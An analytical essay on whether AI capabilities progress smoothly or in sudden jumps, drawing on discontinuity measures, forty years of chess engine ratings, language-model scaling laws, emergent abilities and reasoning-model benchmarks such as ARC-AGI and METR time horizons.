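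Tx = T(Px) = P(Tx)

so P leaves Tx where it is as well. The points that P leaves alone therefore form an invariant subspace, which is what the counterexample must not have. Claude's construction instead connects copies of the same block through small perturbations.

The idea was new but compact. It changed one part of a recent construction, and all the concepts involved (operators, projections, limits) were familiar from textbooks. If the model's weights stayed fixed for those nine days, as they normally do once training ends, it learned a result that was only weeks old from its input and went beyond it. Byrnes's argument allows for this, because the new material rested on concepts already in the weights. He predicts failure when a model has to build many new concepts on top of one another.

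The proofs do count against the view of Yuan Cao, a former DeepMind scientist, as described in Transformer. Cao thinks that fixed weights prevent language models from producing truly new ideas on their own. He compares a model to a net that gets denser with more data and parameters but always has some holes. An equation that solves a 35-year-old problem in every dimension is new by most standards. If recombining known mathematics didn't count as new, most human proofs wouldn't be new either.

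Humans did much of the groundwork. Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *El problema de Navier-Stokes, resuelto* (2026), written after AI helped solve the Navier-Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow, gives much of the credit to Diego Córdoba, who had worked on it for years, and his former student Luis Martínez Zoroa. Mathematicians had also developed the theory around local smoothing for decades. The AI systems did not have to invent these fields, so the proofs don't show whether they could have. The proofs do show that problems which defeated experts for decades may not require a new field, so it is riskier to call a capability out of reach on the grounds that it seems to need one.

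### Whether AI needs a new paradigm

Many of the researchers who expect a better learning method want systems that learn mainly from their own experience. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argues that general methods using a lot of computation beat methods built on human knowledge, so people often cite it in favour of scaling. But he ends by asking for systems that can discover things as people do, rather than contain what people have discovered. A model that has learned mostly from human writing fits his argument for general methods better than it fits this goal.

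David Silver, who led the AlphaZero work and was once Sutton's student, founded a company to pursue reinforcement learning without human data. He raised over $1 billion for it in April, according to Transformer. Yann LeCun's company has raised a similar amount. LeCun wants to train models that predict an abstract summary of what will happen next, leaving out irrelevant detail, and to combine them with a system that acts and learns from the consequences. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, thinks there is about a 50% chance that one or two big ideas are still missing.

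Scott Alexander accepts for the sake of argument that they are missing, and asks how long they would take to find. In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, he uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted a years will probably last about a more. In its usual form, the chance of waiting longer than t more years is

a / (a + t)

The transformer is nine years old, so the chance that something equally important replaces it is 50% within nine more years (1 − 9/18) and 25% within three (1 − 9/12). Alexander dates modern deep learning to 2010, so the chance of another advance as large as deep learning reaches 25% after about five years. Many people who think language models are sufficient expect human-level AI to take about that long anyway.

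The estimate depends heavily on how basic the missing idea is. Neural networks are about 70 years old, so by the same formula, an equally basic change would have a 25% chance of arriving within about 23 years. Training models to reason at length dates from 2024, so a change comparable to that would have the same chance of arriving within eight months. Lindy's law is also only a guess for someone who knows nothing but a thing's age. Alexander thinks the true wait will be shorter, because there are far more AI researchers than before and AI has begun to help them.

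He also argues that a new paradigm would not change the forecast much. While scaling works, companies have little reason to take risks on alternatives. If it stopped working, they would try the proposals they already had, and progress would resume at about the old rate. The transformer took five years to lead to ChatGPT, but most of that time went into building up scale, and the computing power now exists. But companies seem less passive than he suggests. OpenAI has hired Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, to study new designs while its current models are still improving.

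Byrnes, by contrast, argues in *Foom & Doom 1* that intelligence has a fairly simple core that nobody has discovered yet, and that the human brain proves it exists. He thinks a method based on this core would need very little training compute compared with language models. Companies would then already have far more compute than the method needed when they found it, so progress would not have to resume at the old rate.

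## What counts as a discontinuous jump, and the record of chess engines

Past cases can help show whether Byrnes or Alexander is right about new methods, but only if there is a way to measure how sudden each change was.

*Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, defines a discontinuity as abrupt progress far above the earlier trend. It measures the size of a discontinuity by how many years early the progress came. If chess engines have been gaining 40 rating points a year and a new engine suddenly adds 160, that is a four-year jump.

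To find the size of a jump D, AI Impacts (2019) also subtracts the time that has passed since the last record:

D = (gain since the last record) / (earlier gain per year) − (years since the last record)

If the 160 points arrive a year after the previous record, D is 160/40 − 1, or three years. If they arrive after four years without progress, D is zero, because the new engine has only caught up with the trend. AI Impacts calls a jump substantial if D is at least ten years and large if D is at least 100. A jump is robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point plainly departs from it.

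The earlier rate depends partly on a judgment about which past data belong to the same trend. A sudden gain of 160 points is a four-year jump if the earlier rate was 40 points a year, but only a two-year jump if it was 80.

A new method can also change the rate of progress without causing much of a jump. If engines start gaining 80 points a year instead of 40, they are one year ahead of the old trend after one year and ten years ahead after ten, but no single year's gain is dramatic.

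### How the measure changes the answer

In 1858, the first transatlantic telegraph cable took 16 hours to carry a message of 98 words, while ships took over a week. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) notes that a ship was still faster for messages of more than about 1,400 words. The cable was therefore a jump of about 2,000 years' progress for short messages and possibly no progress for long ones.

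The size of a jump also depends on the expected shape of the trend. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship of the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. Measured against a linear or exponential trend in ship size, it was around 400 years early. But British warships had been growing at an accelerating rate, and measured against that trend, it was 11 or 13 years early.

Some measures also show no change until progress passes a threshold. Aeroplanes became faster every few years after 1903, but this did not affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until a plane could fly that far without stopping. The first to do so, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the best passenger ships. Grace makes a similar point about long-range missiles and adds that someone watching the trend in rocket speeds could have predicted the jump.

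In chess, a machine's first match win against the world champion is a threshold of this kind. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, but it ran on specialized hardware. The best program on ordinary computers that year had a rating of 2418, several hundred points below Kasparov's. An engine that gains 55 points a year needs about 15 years to go from scoring 8% against a fixed opponent to scoring 92%, but it becomes the favourite at a single point in that period, when its score passes 50%.

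### New ideas and better performance

In September 2021, Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment, discussed with Ajeya Cotra and Eliezer Yudkowsky how abruptly AI might progress. Christiano expected fairly smooth progress, and Yudkowsky expected a sharp break. They included AlphaGo and its successors among their test cases.

Christiano estimated that Go programs had been gaining about 200 Elo points a year before DeepMind's work. He put AlphaGo Zero, which he called AlphaZero, about 3,200 points above the best system of 2012. At the earlier rate, that gain would have taken 16 years, but it took about five, which put AlphaGo Zero 11 years ahead of the trend. Faster hardware explained at least two of those 11 years, and ratings based on self-play tend to exaggerate differences between strong programs. Overall, his best guess was a jump of about ten years.

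Yudkowsky worried that smooth trends are easy to find in hindsight, because someone can search many possible measures for one that makes an event seem predictable. Christiano had first counted in stones, the handicap that Go players give weaker opponents, and Yudkowsky thought Elo was the more obvious choice. Christiano replied that his stones were only a conversion from Elo. The change still mattered somewhat, since his first estimate in stones had been about six years. Christiano also pointed out that the Go trend he used had been published before AlphaGo.

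Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed more about what AlphaGo implies. Christiano thinks AlphaGo could make so much progress because hardly anyone had invested in Go programs before. He expects progress to come in jumps in small, neglected fields and more smoothly in fields with a lot of money and many researchers, where someone quickly finds each available improvement. Yudkowsky thinks AI could develop like the atomic bomb or the Wright brothers' first aeroplane, where one invention mattered more than the industry's previous trend.

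In a later comment thread, a reader suggested that new algorithms often make performance jump. In sorting, for example, a simple method that compares neighbouring items needs up to about n² steps for n items, while merge sort needs about n log₂ n. For a million items, that is about a trillion steps compared with 20 million.

Christiano replied that such jumps are rare on problems people care about. Researchers usually find a fairly good algorithm early, while the problems they can tackle are still small, and then improve it slowly. He guessed that big jumps make up about 10% of progress on a logarithmic scale. The reader conceded that performance is much more continuous than ideas, because turning an idea into performance takes money, work and further ideas.

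This matters for step 4 of the chess argument. Christiano thinks most new technologies start out worse than their rivals but improve faster, and that observers have plenty of data before the new technology overtakes the old one. One critic replied that a technology attracts few resources while it is still worse, which leaves room for very fast improvement once people switch to it. Cars offer some support for both views. Bad cars existed for years, but someone who had invested in horses may still have been surprised by how quickly horses lost their market.

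Another critic asked where one field ends and the next begins. AI is crowded, but a small group could have an idea that nobody else is working on. If that idea counts as its own field, a jump there would be consistent with Christiano's rule, so the rule would be little help in predicting whether AI as a whole will jump.

### Forty years of chess engines

Chess has an unusually long record to test these views against. From 1984 to 2023, the Swedish Chess Computer Association rated programs by having them play one another on standard hardware. These are some of the leaders at the end of the year:

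| Year | Top program | Rating | Points gained per year since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | Novag Super Constellation | 1631 | – |
| 1990 | Mephisto Portorose | 2138 | 85 |
| 1996 | Rebel 8.0 | 2337 | 33 |
| 2002 | Deep Fritz 7.0 | 2759 | 70 |
| 2007 | Rybka 2.3.1 | 2935 | 35 |
| 2008 | Deep Rybka 3 | 3238 | 303 |
| 2013 | Komodo 5.1 | 3241 | 1 |
| 2018 | Stockfish 9 | 3502 | 52 |
| 2020 | Stockfish 12 | 3573 | 36 |
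| 2023 | Leela Chess Zero | 3586 | 4 |

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* examined the years up to 2018 and found no jump equal to ten or more years of progress at the previous rate. The largest, in 2008, was about four years. In the table, the top rating rose by about 57 points a year from 1984 to 2007, so the 303 points gained in 2008 equalled 5.3 years of progress at that rate. Subtracting the one year that had passed leaves about four.

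In 2008, Rybka 3 replaced an earlier version of Rybka just as the association began using much faster computers with eight times as much memory. The average program on the list gained about 120 points at that time, probably because of the new computers. That leaves around 180 points for Rybka 3, or a jump of a little over two years' progress. Other rating lists, which had not changed their hardware, also showed a large gain when Rybka 3 appeared, so the software clearly contributed.

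The top rating on the list then stayed flat for five years, and by 2013 it was slightly below the 1984–2007 trend. A forecast that treated the jump as the start of a faster trend would have been much too high.

AI Impacts estimates that chess programs took about 49 years to climb from beginner to superhuman level. The climb starts in 1957 with a program rated roughly 800, though the sources for such early ratings are poor. It ends in 2006, when Rybka 1.2 reached 2902 on the Swedish list and passed the highest human rating. This is an average of 43 points a year. If the climb ends with Deep Blue's victory instead, it took 40 years.

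This record includes many changes in how engines search and evaluate positions, and much faster hardware, but none of these produced a ten-year jump. The record does not include a switch to a new learning method, because evaluation functions were largely handwritten at the time.

### Jumps in other technologies

Large jumps do happen elsewhere. AI Impacts studied 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology. Twenty of the trends had at least one jump of ten years or more, and 12 (32%) had one that was both large and robust. All of the large, robust jumps came from ten events, including the first transatlantic telegraph cable, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic and nuclear weapons.

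Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy released per weight of explosive. Earlier explosives had improved about fourfold in a thousand years, and the first nuclear bombs were over 2,000 times more powerful by weight than the best of them. It is much less clear whether they were also a jump in destruction per dollar.

These percentages are too high for technology in general, because AI Impacts looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. *A prior for technological discontinuities* gives a lower figure from a separate list of 50 technologies. It identifies 12 with big discontinuities and guesses that a closer look would confirm about a third of them, or 4 of the 50 technologies, as large and robust.

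On average, each trend in the AI Impacts collection had one large, robust jump per thousand years. We can't apply this rate directly to modern AI, because some of the trends go back to the time of the pyramids, when records were sparse and progress was very slow. Still, even the technologies in this selected group rarely jumped ahead by a century's worth of progress in any given decade.

One of the trends comes from ImageNet, an annual machine learning competition for classifying pictures. In 2012, a neural network called AlexNet won it by a wide margin. The win persuaded many researchers to take up deep learning, which was certainly a larger effect than the drop in that year's error rate. AI Impacts found that AlexNet's error rate was not ten years ahead of the trend, but the trend consisted of only two earlier years of results, so this is weak evidence that AlexNet was an ordinary improvement.

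### AlphaZero in chess

Chess engines have since changed their method twice, and both changes replaced handwritten evaluation with a neural network. The first came with AlphaZero's self-play.

AlphaZero led a 2016 version of Stockfish by about 100 Elo points in their first match and 52 in their second. The Stockfish developers later reported that Stockfish 11, released in January 2020, was 150 points stronger than the version that had lost to AlphaZero, which is a gain of a little under 50 points a year. At that rate, AlphaZero's lead equaled one to two years of Stockfish's progress. Since the version it played was already about a year old at the time of the first match, the jump was about a year at most.

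Stockfish 11 still had a handwritten evaluation function, so the old method seems to have caught up with the 2017 AlphaZero in about two years. The comparison is indirect because the two never played each other, and gains measured between versions of one engine tend to be inflated.

Essentially the same learning method was about ten years ahead of the trend in Go and about one year ahead in chess. This fits Christiano's explanation, because programmers had put far more work into chess engines than into Go programs. But Go may also suit neural networks better, because good rules for evaluating Go positions are hard to write by hand. Two games are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

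Measured by speed of improvement, AlphaZero was an enormous jump in chess too. It went from random moves to the level of Stockfish in four hours of training, whereas people had been improving chess engines for 60 years. A rating list cannot show this difference because it records only how strong the best engine is, not how long it took to build. Christiano accepted that if AI systems became able to improve AI in the way AlphaZero had learned to play, progress would be extremely fast.

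### The neural evaluation in Stockfish

In August 2020, Stockfish's developers added a small neural network to its existing search. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* explains that programmers had trained the network on millions of positions that an engine had evaluated with a moderately deep search. The network could then give a similar evaluation immediately, and the search could start from that evaluation.

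The difficulty was speed, because an engine has to evaluate millions of positions a second. A chess move usually changes only two squares, the one the piece leaves and the one it reaches, so most of the network's inputs stay the same from one position to the next. The engine keeps the results of the first layer and updates only the parts that the move affects. This makes the network fast enough to run on an ordinary processor. Programmers of engines for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, developed the technique first.

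In a test of 60,000 fast games, the version with the network won 24,193, lost 8,543 and drew the rest, a gain of 93 Elo points. Doggers reports in *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger* that Stockfish 12, the first full release with the network, was about 130 points stronger than Stockfish 11.

Stockfish gained just under 50 points a year before the network, so the 93-point jump equals about two years of progress. The Stockfish developers wrote in 2021 that the engine had gained about 80 points a year over the previous five years. At that rate, the jump would equal a little over one year, but the average includes the gains from the network itself. A reader of the forum thread *SPCC*, after seeing a test in which the network led Stockfish 11 by 112 points, thought the old version would need about three years to catch up.

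The Swedish list shows no jump. Its top rating rose by 44 points in 2020, less than in an average year. It rose by just five points in 2021, although Christiano, who looked at the list that year, suspected that the full effect would appear only after developers had refined the networks.

Developers did refine the networks after the switch, though. *SF wiki exploration* quotes Stockfish's documentation, which puts the handwritten evaluation about 250 points behind by the time the developers deleted it in August 2023. The gap had been about 90 points three years earlier, so most of the neural evaluation's advantage came from work done after the switch, as Christiano would expect of a new technology. But the neural evaluation had not spent years as a visibly weaker option within Stockfish before the switch.

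Progress has continued since, with no sign of another jump. Pohl (2026), who runs long matches between versions of Stockfish, gives these ratings:

| Version | Date | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 16 | June 2023 | 3811 |
| Stockfish 17 | September 2024 | 3846 |
| Stockfish 18 | January 2026 | 3875 |
| Stockfish 19 | September 2026 | 3905 |
| Best test version | November 2026 | 3920 |

From Stockfish 16 to 19, the gain is 94 points, or about 30 a year. The developers announced gains of up to 46, 46 and 44 points for the same three releases. These add up to at most 136 points, which is still only about 43 a year.

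### Why ratings flatten near perfect play

The Swedish list rose by 13 points in its last three years, while Stockfish's tests kept showing large improvements. Draws probably explain much of this difference. The Stockfish developers report that the best engines draw nearly every game against rivals of similar strength if the opening is balanced and they have enough time.

In one example, an engine wins 19 games, loses 2 and draws 79. It scores 58.5%, which corresponds to a lead of about 60 Elo points. If the engines had drawn no games but kept the same ratio of wins to losses, the winner would have scored about 90%, for a lead of 391 points.

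The tests of Stockfish's neural evaluation show the same effect. In the fast games, the new version won 2.8 games for each loss. In a second test, with twice as much time and eight processor threads for each engine, it won 4.8 games for each loss. But the share of draws rose from 45% to 61%, and the measured gain fell slightly, from 93 points to 89.

Slower games therefore make the same difference in skill look smaller. Muller, in *Rating calculations and different time controls*, describes an engine that scores 60% against an opponent in fast games but only about 55% in slow ones, because the share of draws doubles. This cuts its rating lead from 70 points to 35. In early 2026, one group rated Stockfish 17.1 at almost 3800 on its list for very fast games and 3600 on its list for slower ones. Kominek, in *Real engine ELO* (2026), argues that neither rating is wrong, since the two lists are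 separate rating pools and fast games are more sensitive to differences between engines.

Testers get around this by starting games from positions that favour one side and having each engine play both colours. In Pohl's 39,000 games, White won 36.5% and Black won 41 games, about 0.1%. The stronger engine comes out ahead by winning with White and holding the draw with Black. The choice of openings therefore affects how large the differences between engines appear.

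If chess is a draw with perfect play, this compression has a limit. An engine that draws 98 of 100 games against a perfect opponent and loses two scores 49%, which puts it only about seven Elo points behind. No engine, whatever its method, could lead it by more than about that in direct games. A perfect player might still widen the rating gap by beating weaker engines more often.

The top engines from different developers already have very similar ratings. In Fischer random chess, the top five on the list Banks published in September 2026 were within 21 points of one another. They may have reached similar strength because their programmers share ideas, or differences in their strength may now barely show in the ratings.

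For this reason, the record since about 2020 is weak evidence about whether new methods cause large jumps. At the average rate on the Swedish list, a ten-year jump would be over 500 points, and the scale may not have that much room above today's engines. The years from 1984 to 2008 are better evidence, because the best engines then were far enough from perfect play for a large jump to show.

Compute is a better measure of progress than ratings among the strongest engines, because a gain in speed does not shrink when more games end in draws. The Stockfish developers estimated that Stockfish 17 could analyse games at least six times faster than Stockfish 14 at roughly the same quality. Converting that speedup into rating points requires knowing how many points extra compute is worth.

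### Old engines on new computers

Running one engine with increasing compute answers that question, and is the closest available test of a fixed method in chess. It doesn't directly test a learning method, because an engine with a handwritten evaluation learns nothing and uses the extra compute to search for longer.

The gain from doubling a chess engine's compute falls steeply as compute grows. Hippke, a LessWrong contributor who has run several such experiments, reported in the comments on Christiano's *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021) that each doubling adds about 300 points when an engine has very little compute, and about 30 after roughly ten doublings. In the range where engines usually run, he reported a gain of about 70, though another commenter thought this was too high.

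A sixfold saving in compute is equivalent to about 2.6 doublings. It would add around 780 points at the bottom of this range, 180 in the middle and 80 near the top. The same software improvement could look like a jump of more than ten years or less than two, depending on how strong engines already were.

Falling gains do not by themselves imply a ceiling. Two simple formulas both start at 300 points for the first doubling and reach 30 at the tenth:

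| Doubling | Each gain is 77% of the one before | Gain is 300 divided by the number of the doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 300 | 300 |
| 5th | 108 | 60 |
| 10th | 30 | 30 |
| 20th | 2 | 15 |
| All after the 10th | 103 | No limit |

Under the first formula, unlimited compute would add only 103 points after the tenth doubling. Under the second, the rating would keep rising, but the next ten doublings would require about 1,000 times as much compute to add 200 points. Hippke's own fit, a logarithm of a logarithm, behaves like the second. In either case, the rating must stop rising once play is perfect, but an engine would reach a budget limit long before that.

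Hippke also estimated how much of the progress from 2013 to 2021 came from faster computers. A good home processor could search about 10 million positions a second in 2013 and 78 million in 2021, roughly three doublings. Hippke gave Stockfish 3 and Stockfish 13 different amounts of time, and attributed 30–50% of the gain in rating to compute and the rest to better algorithms. Each doubling adds less than the one before, so algorithms account for a larger share over longer periods.

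Twenty-five years of faster hardware did not bring an old chess engine close to a new one. Hippke ran Rebel 6, a strong engine of the 1990s, against a 2021 version of Stockfish on the same modern computer, and Stockfish won all 1,000 games. We can't tell from this how large the gap was, because an engine that loses every game could be 1,000 rating points weaker or 2,000.

These experiments support part of step 4. A fixed engine gains less and less from extra compute, and engines with better methods become much stronger. But the better methods arrived through a long series of improvements, and the Swedish list shows that the gains added up gradually.

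Christiano asked whether newer engines are better in general or just better suited to bigger computers. He proposed two matches to find out. In one, the old engine runs on a computer of its own time, and the new engine gets only as much compute as it needs to win. In the other, the new engine runs on a modern computer, and the old engine gets as much compute as it needs to win.

Suppose the new engine needs 1% of the old computer's power to match the old engine running on that computer, while the old engine needs 10,000 times the new computer's power to match the new engine running on the new one. The new software is then 100 times more efficient at the old level of play and 10,000 times more efficient at the new level. The remaining factor of 100 comes from adapting the software to bigger computers. Christiano offered up to $10,000 for a convincing version of the experiment. Hippke's tests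 covered parts of it, but Christiano wanted stricter controls, especially on memory.

Some of the progress clearly is adaptation to newer hardware. Modern engines store more positions in memory than a 1990s computer could hold, and one commenter noted that Stockfish's neural evaluation alone needs more memory than a 1997 machine had. Hippke found that Leela, which relies on a larger network, gains slightly more from extra compute than traditional engines do but performs worse than they do when compute is very limited, so a test on small computers would have underrated it.

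The split between general improvement and adaptation to bigger computers affects how suddenly a new method could arrive. If a modern engine could beat a 1990s one with 1% of the hardware, then anyone who had thought of its algorithms in the 1990s could have cut the hardware needed by a factor of 100 at once. Byrnes expects something like this for AI. If the modern engine's advantage depends mostly on bigger computers, its algorithms would have helped little in the 1990s, and progress would have had to wait for better hardware.

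## Whether new algorithms have made language models jump

Christiano asked whether newer chess algorithms are better on all computers or mainly on bigger ones. The same question is easier to test for language models, because their error falls along a predictable curve as training compute grows.

### Scaling laws for pretraining

In pretraining, developers measure a model's error by its loss, which is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A loss of 2.3 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about one in ten.

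A scaling law relates the loss L to training compute C:

L = E + a · C^(−α)

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the reducible loss, and researchers fit a and α to training runs. The reducible loss follows a power law, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplies it by the same factor. If α is 0.1, ten times more compute reduces it by about 21%, and halving it takes about 1,000 times more compute.

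### How an advantage can grow with compute

The compute-equivalent gain of a new algorithm is the factor by which it cuts the compute needed to match an old algorithm's performance. If the old algorithm needs 1,000 units of compute to reach some loss and the new one needs 200, the gain is 5.

Some algorithms have the same gain at every scale. But suppose the new algorithm improves the exponent, so that its reducible loss is b · C^(−β), with β larger than α. Setting the two reducible losses equal and solving for the compute each algorithm needs gives

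gain = k · C^(1 − α/β)

Here C is the compute the old algorithm uses, and k is a constant. Because α/β is below 1, the gain grows with C.

In the example below, algorithm P always has a gain of 3. Algorithm Q improves the exponent from 0.067 to 0.093 and matches the old algorithm at 10^16 operations.

| Compute used by the old algorithm | Gain of P | Gain of Q |
|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | 3 | 0.3 |
| 10^16 | 3 | 1 |
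| 10^18 | 3 | 3.6 |
| 10^20 | 3 | 13 |
| 10^22 | 3 | 48 |

A laboratory that tested P and Q at 10^16 operations would adopt P and drop Q. If it tested them at 10^14 operations, Q would look like a mistake.

### Where the efficiency gains came from

In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated how quickly pretraining had become more efficient by fitting a scaling law, with a term for the year of publication, to about 231 published models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed to reach a given loss had halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. Over the whole period, that comes to about a 22,000-fold reduction in compute.

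The paper's main formula assumes that algorithmic progress helps equally at every scale. Versions in which the exponents could change predicted the data almost as well, so published results alone could not show whether that assumption is correct.

For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained models with and without particular innovations. Most of the innovations made little difference to efficiency. Changing where and how the network rescales its internal values helped most, improving efficiency by a factor of 1.87, and a better way of encoding word order improved it by a factor of 1.44. Different schedules for the size of the training steps changed efficiency by less than 5%.

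The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains from four changes made after 2017 predicts a combined gain of 3.55 times, but the measured gain was 1.33 times. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that an old part may work worse in a modern network than in the one it was designed for. If so, testing one part at a time exaggerates each part's contribution.

The exception was the transformer, which replaced the LSTM (long short-term memory network) in language modelling after 2017. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and updates an internal memory, while a transformer can look back directly at every earlier token in its input. The fitted exponents were 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for a modern transformer. Halving the reducible loss therefore takes about 31,000 times more compute for the LSTM and about 1,700 times more for the transformer, so each halving multiplies the transformer's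 efficiency advantage by 18. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times at the harder target of 2.5.

A second change also mattered more at larger scales, although it involved no new network. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published a scaling law that treats the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D separately:

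L = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

Training compute is about 6ND, so a developer with ten times as much compute can use it for a larger model, more data or both. For a model with one billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, the loss formula gives 2.58. Using all the extra compute for a larger model lowers the loss to 2.39, while increasing model size and data by the same factor lowers it to 2.32. Under an earlier law, published by Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI in 2020, the developer would have made the model 5.4 times larger and used only 1.9 times as much data. Developers who followed that law wasted more compute as their models grew.

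Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolated to the compute of a typical notable model in 2023, about 1.3 × 10^22 operations:

| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of the total, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Better split between model size and data | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6 | 12% |

Because the gains multiply, each change's share of the total is best calculated with logarithms. By that measure, the first two changes account for 88%. All the gains multiply to about 3,360, which is 6.5 times smaller than 22,000. Better data, better ways of dividing text into tokens and many small innovations might make up the difference.

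The extrapolation goes far beyond the experiments. The largest transformer tested had 29 million parameters, and 2023 compute was tens of thousands of times what its training used. Changing the gap between the two exponents by up to 25% in either direction can move the total from 3,360 to anywhere between 485 and 35,860, even if the curves still match the results measured at 10^16 operations. The models also read only 128 tokens at a time, so the experiments don't measure any advantage transformers have on longer texts.

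*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from the research organization Forethought, argues that the share of progress that depends on scale may be even larger. Gundlach and colleagues assumed a constant twofold gain for mixture-of-experts models, in which each token uses only part of the network. Two other studies found that the gain grew with compute. One estimated a 7-fold gain at 10^22 operations, and the other a 20-fold gain at 10^20.

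### How large the transformer's advantage was

Published figures for the transformer's gain range from 6 to 352, mostly because they apply to different amounts of compute. Forethought gives 6 at about 10^15 operations, 28 at about 10^17 and 91 at the 2017 level of compute. These figures probably come from an earlier version of the study by Gundlach and colleagues, and the current version gives 7.9, 29 and 77. Ho and colleagues had earlier estimated the gain at about 60.

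The figures are also for different transformers. The 7.9 and 29 are for a modern one, so they include the effect of improvements made after 2017. The 352 is for an early design whose developers followed Kaplan's law.

The compute used for notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year, so a 77-fold gain would have been worth about three years of growth, well short of a ten-year discontinuity. The advantage then grew as developers trained larger models, which made one invention look like a steady flow of them. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the efficiency of recent models rises by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but does not rise when measured against ordinary transformers.

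The fits also bear on whether the LSTM had a lower ceiling. When Gundlach and colleagues estimated E separately for each type of network, it came out close to 1.9 for all of them. On this evidence the LSTM was heading for the same final loss and needed far more compute to get there, which makes its disadvantage a budget limit. Matching a well-trained early transformer of 2023 would have taken an LSTM about 1,300 times more compute, or 1.7 × 10^25 operations. Nobody would have spent that on a language model in 2017, but the largest training runs now use around 10^26. (An LSTM would still be much slower to train, because it has to process each text in order.)

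### Emergent abilities

Skills can improve abruptly even when loss falls smoothly. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that it could not be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller ones. On one set of arithmetic problems, versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion parameters scored close to zero, and those with 13 billion or more did much better.

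Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. Suppose an answer has ten digits and counts only if every digit is correct. As the accuracy on each digit rises steadily from 50% to 70% to 90%, the share of correct answers goes from 0.1% to 3% to 35%, which looks like a sudden jump. In a large collection of tasks, over 92% of the apparent cases of emergence appeared under one of two all-or-nothing scores. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for GPT-3's arithmetic, its score rose smoothly.

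Wei answered that people often need the exact result, and a sum with one wrong digit is wrong. Both sides can be right about the same model, since one describes how it improves and the other describes when it becomes useful.

Later work found some sudden improvements that scoring does not explain. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues reported in 2024 that on several tasks, models did no better than guessing until their pretraining loss fell below a certain value, even when the scoring gave partial credit. Charlie Snell and colleagues found that briefly training small models on a task made the ability appear earlier, which let them predict when it would appear in ordinary models trained with up to four times more compute.

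The learning method didn't change during these jumps, so a flat score followed by a steep rise is poor evidence that the old method had reached its limit or that a new one caused the rise.

### Training models to reason

In September 2024, OpenAI released the first versions of o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to write out long reasoning before answering. This is the most recent change in language models that people commonly call a new paradigm.

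It's hard to isolate the effect of new algorithms. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) points out that developers made three changes over the same few months. They used much more reinforcement learning, had models write out their reasoning, and spent more compute on each answer. The first two changed how models are trained and how they answer, while the third only added compute.

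### ARC-AGI

François Chollet created the ARC test, now called ARC-AGI-1, in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and GPT-4o, trained with far more compute, scored 5% in 2024. In December 2024, a preview version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, or 87.5% when it used 172 times more compute.

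This jump in the score looks like what step 4 of the chess argument predicts. But several things besides reasoning training contributed. OpenAI had included most of the public practice puzzles in o3's training. The version of o3 it released in April 2025 used less compute per puzzle and scored 53% at its medium setting. In addition, a puzzle counts as solved only if every square of the answer is right, so the score could have hidden earlier progress.

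The old method could also score well above 5% with more attempts. A few months before o1, someone had GPT-4o write thousands of short programs for each puzzle and kept the ones that reproduced the example grids. This solved about half of a public set of puzzles. GPT-4o's low score was therefore partly due to how people used it.

The pattern repeated on ARC-AGI-2, a harder version introduced in March 2025. The public release of o3 scored about 3%, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 54% that December, and Google reported 77% for Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026. All three models reason before answering, so this second steep rise happened within the new paradigm.

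More recent results suggest that writing out the reasoning is only part of the explanation. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tested OpenAI's model without written reasoning and found much higher performance on tasks that need several steps in sequence, including ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. The model could do tasks that take people roughly 15 to 40 minutes. The testers had expected models to reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade, so Astra may have been about three years early. The time estimate is rough because Astra solved nearly all the tasks in the test.

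### METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures how difficult a task is by how long it takes a human expert. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it is predicted to succeed half the time. METR finds it by fitting a curve to the model's successes and failures, which can be written as

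P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here P is the probability of success, t is the time a human needs, h is the horizon, and b sets how quickly P falls as tasks get longer. If h is four hours and b is 0.8, the model should succeed on 75% of one-hour tasks and 25% of 16-hour tasks. The horizon measures difficulty in human time, and a model often finishes a four-hour task much sooner.

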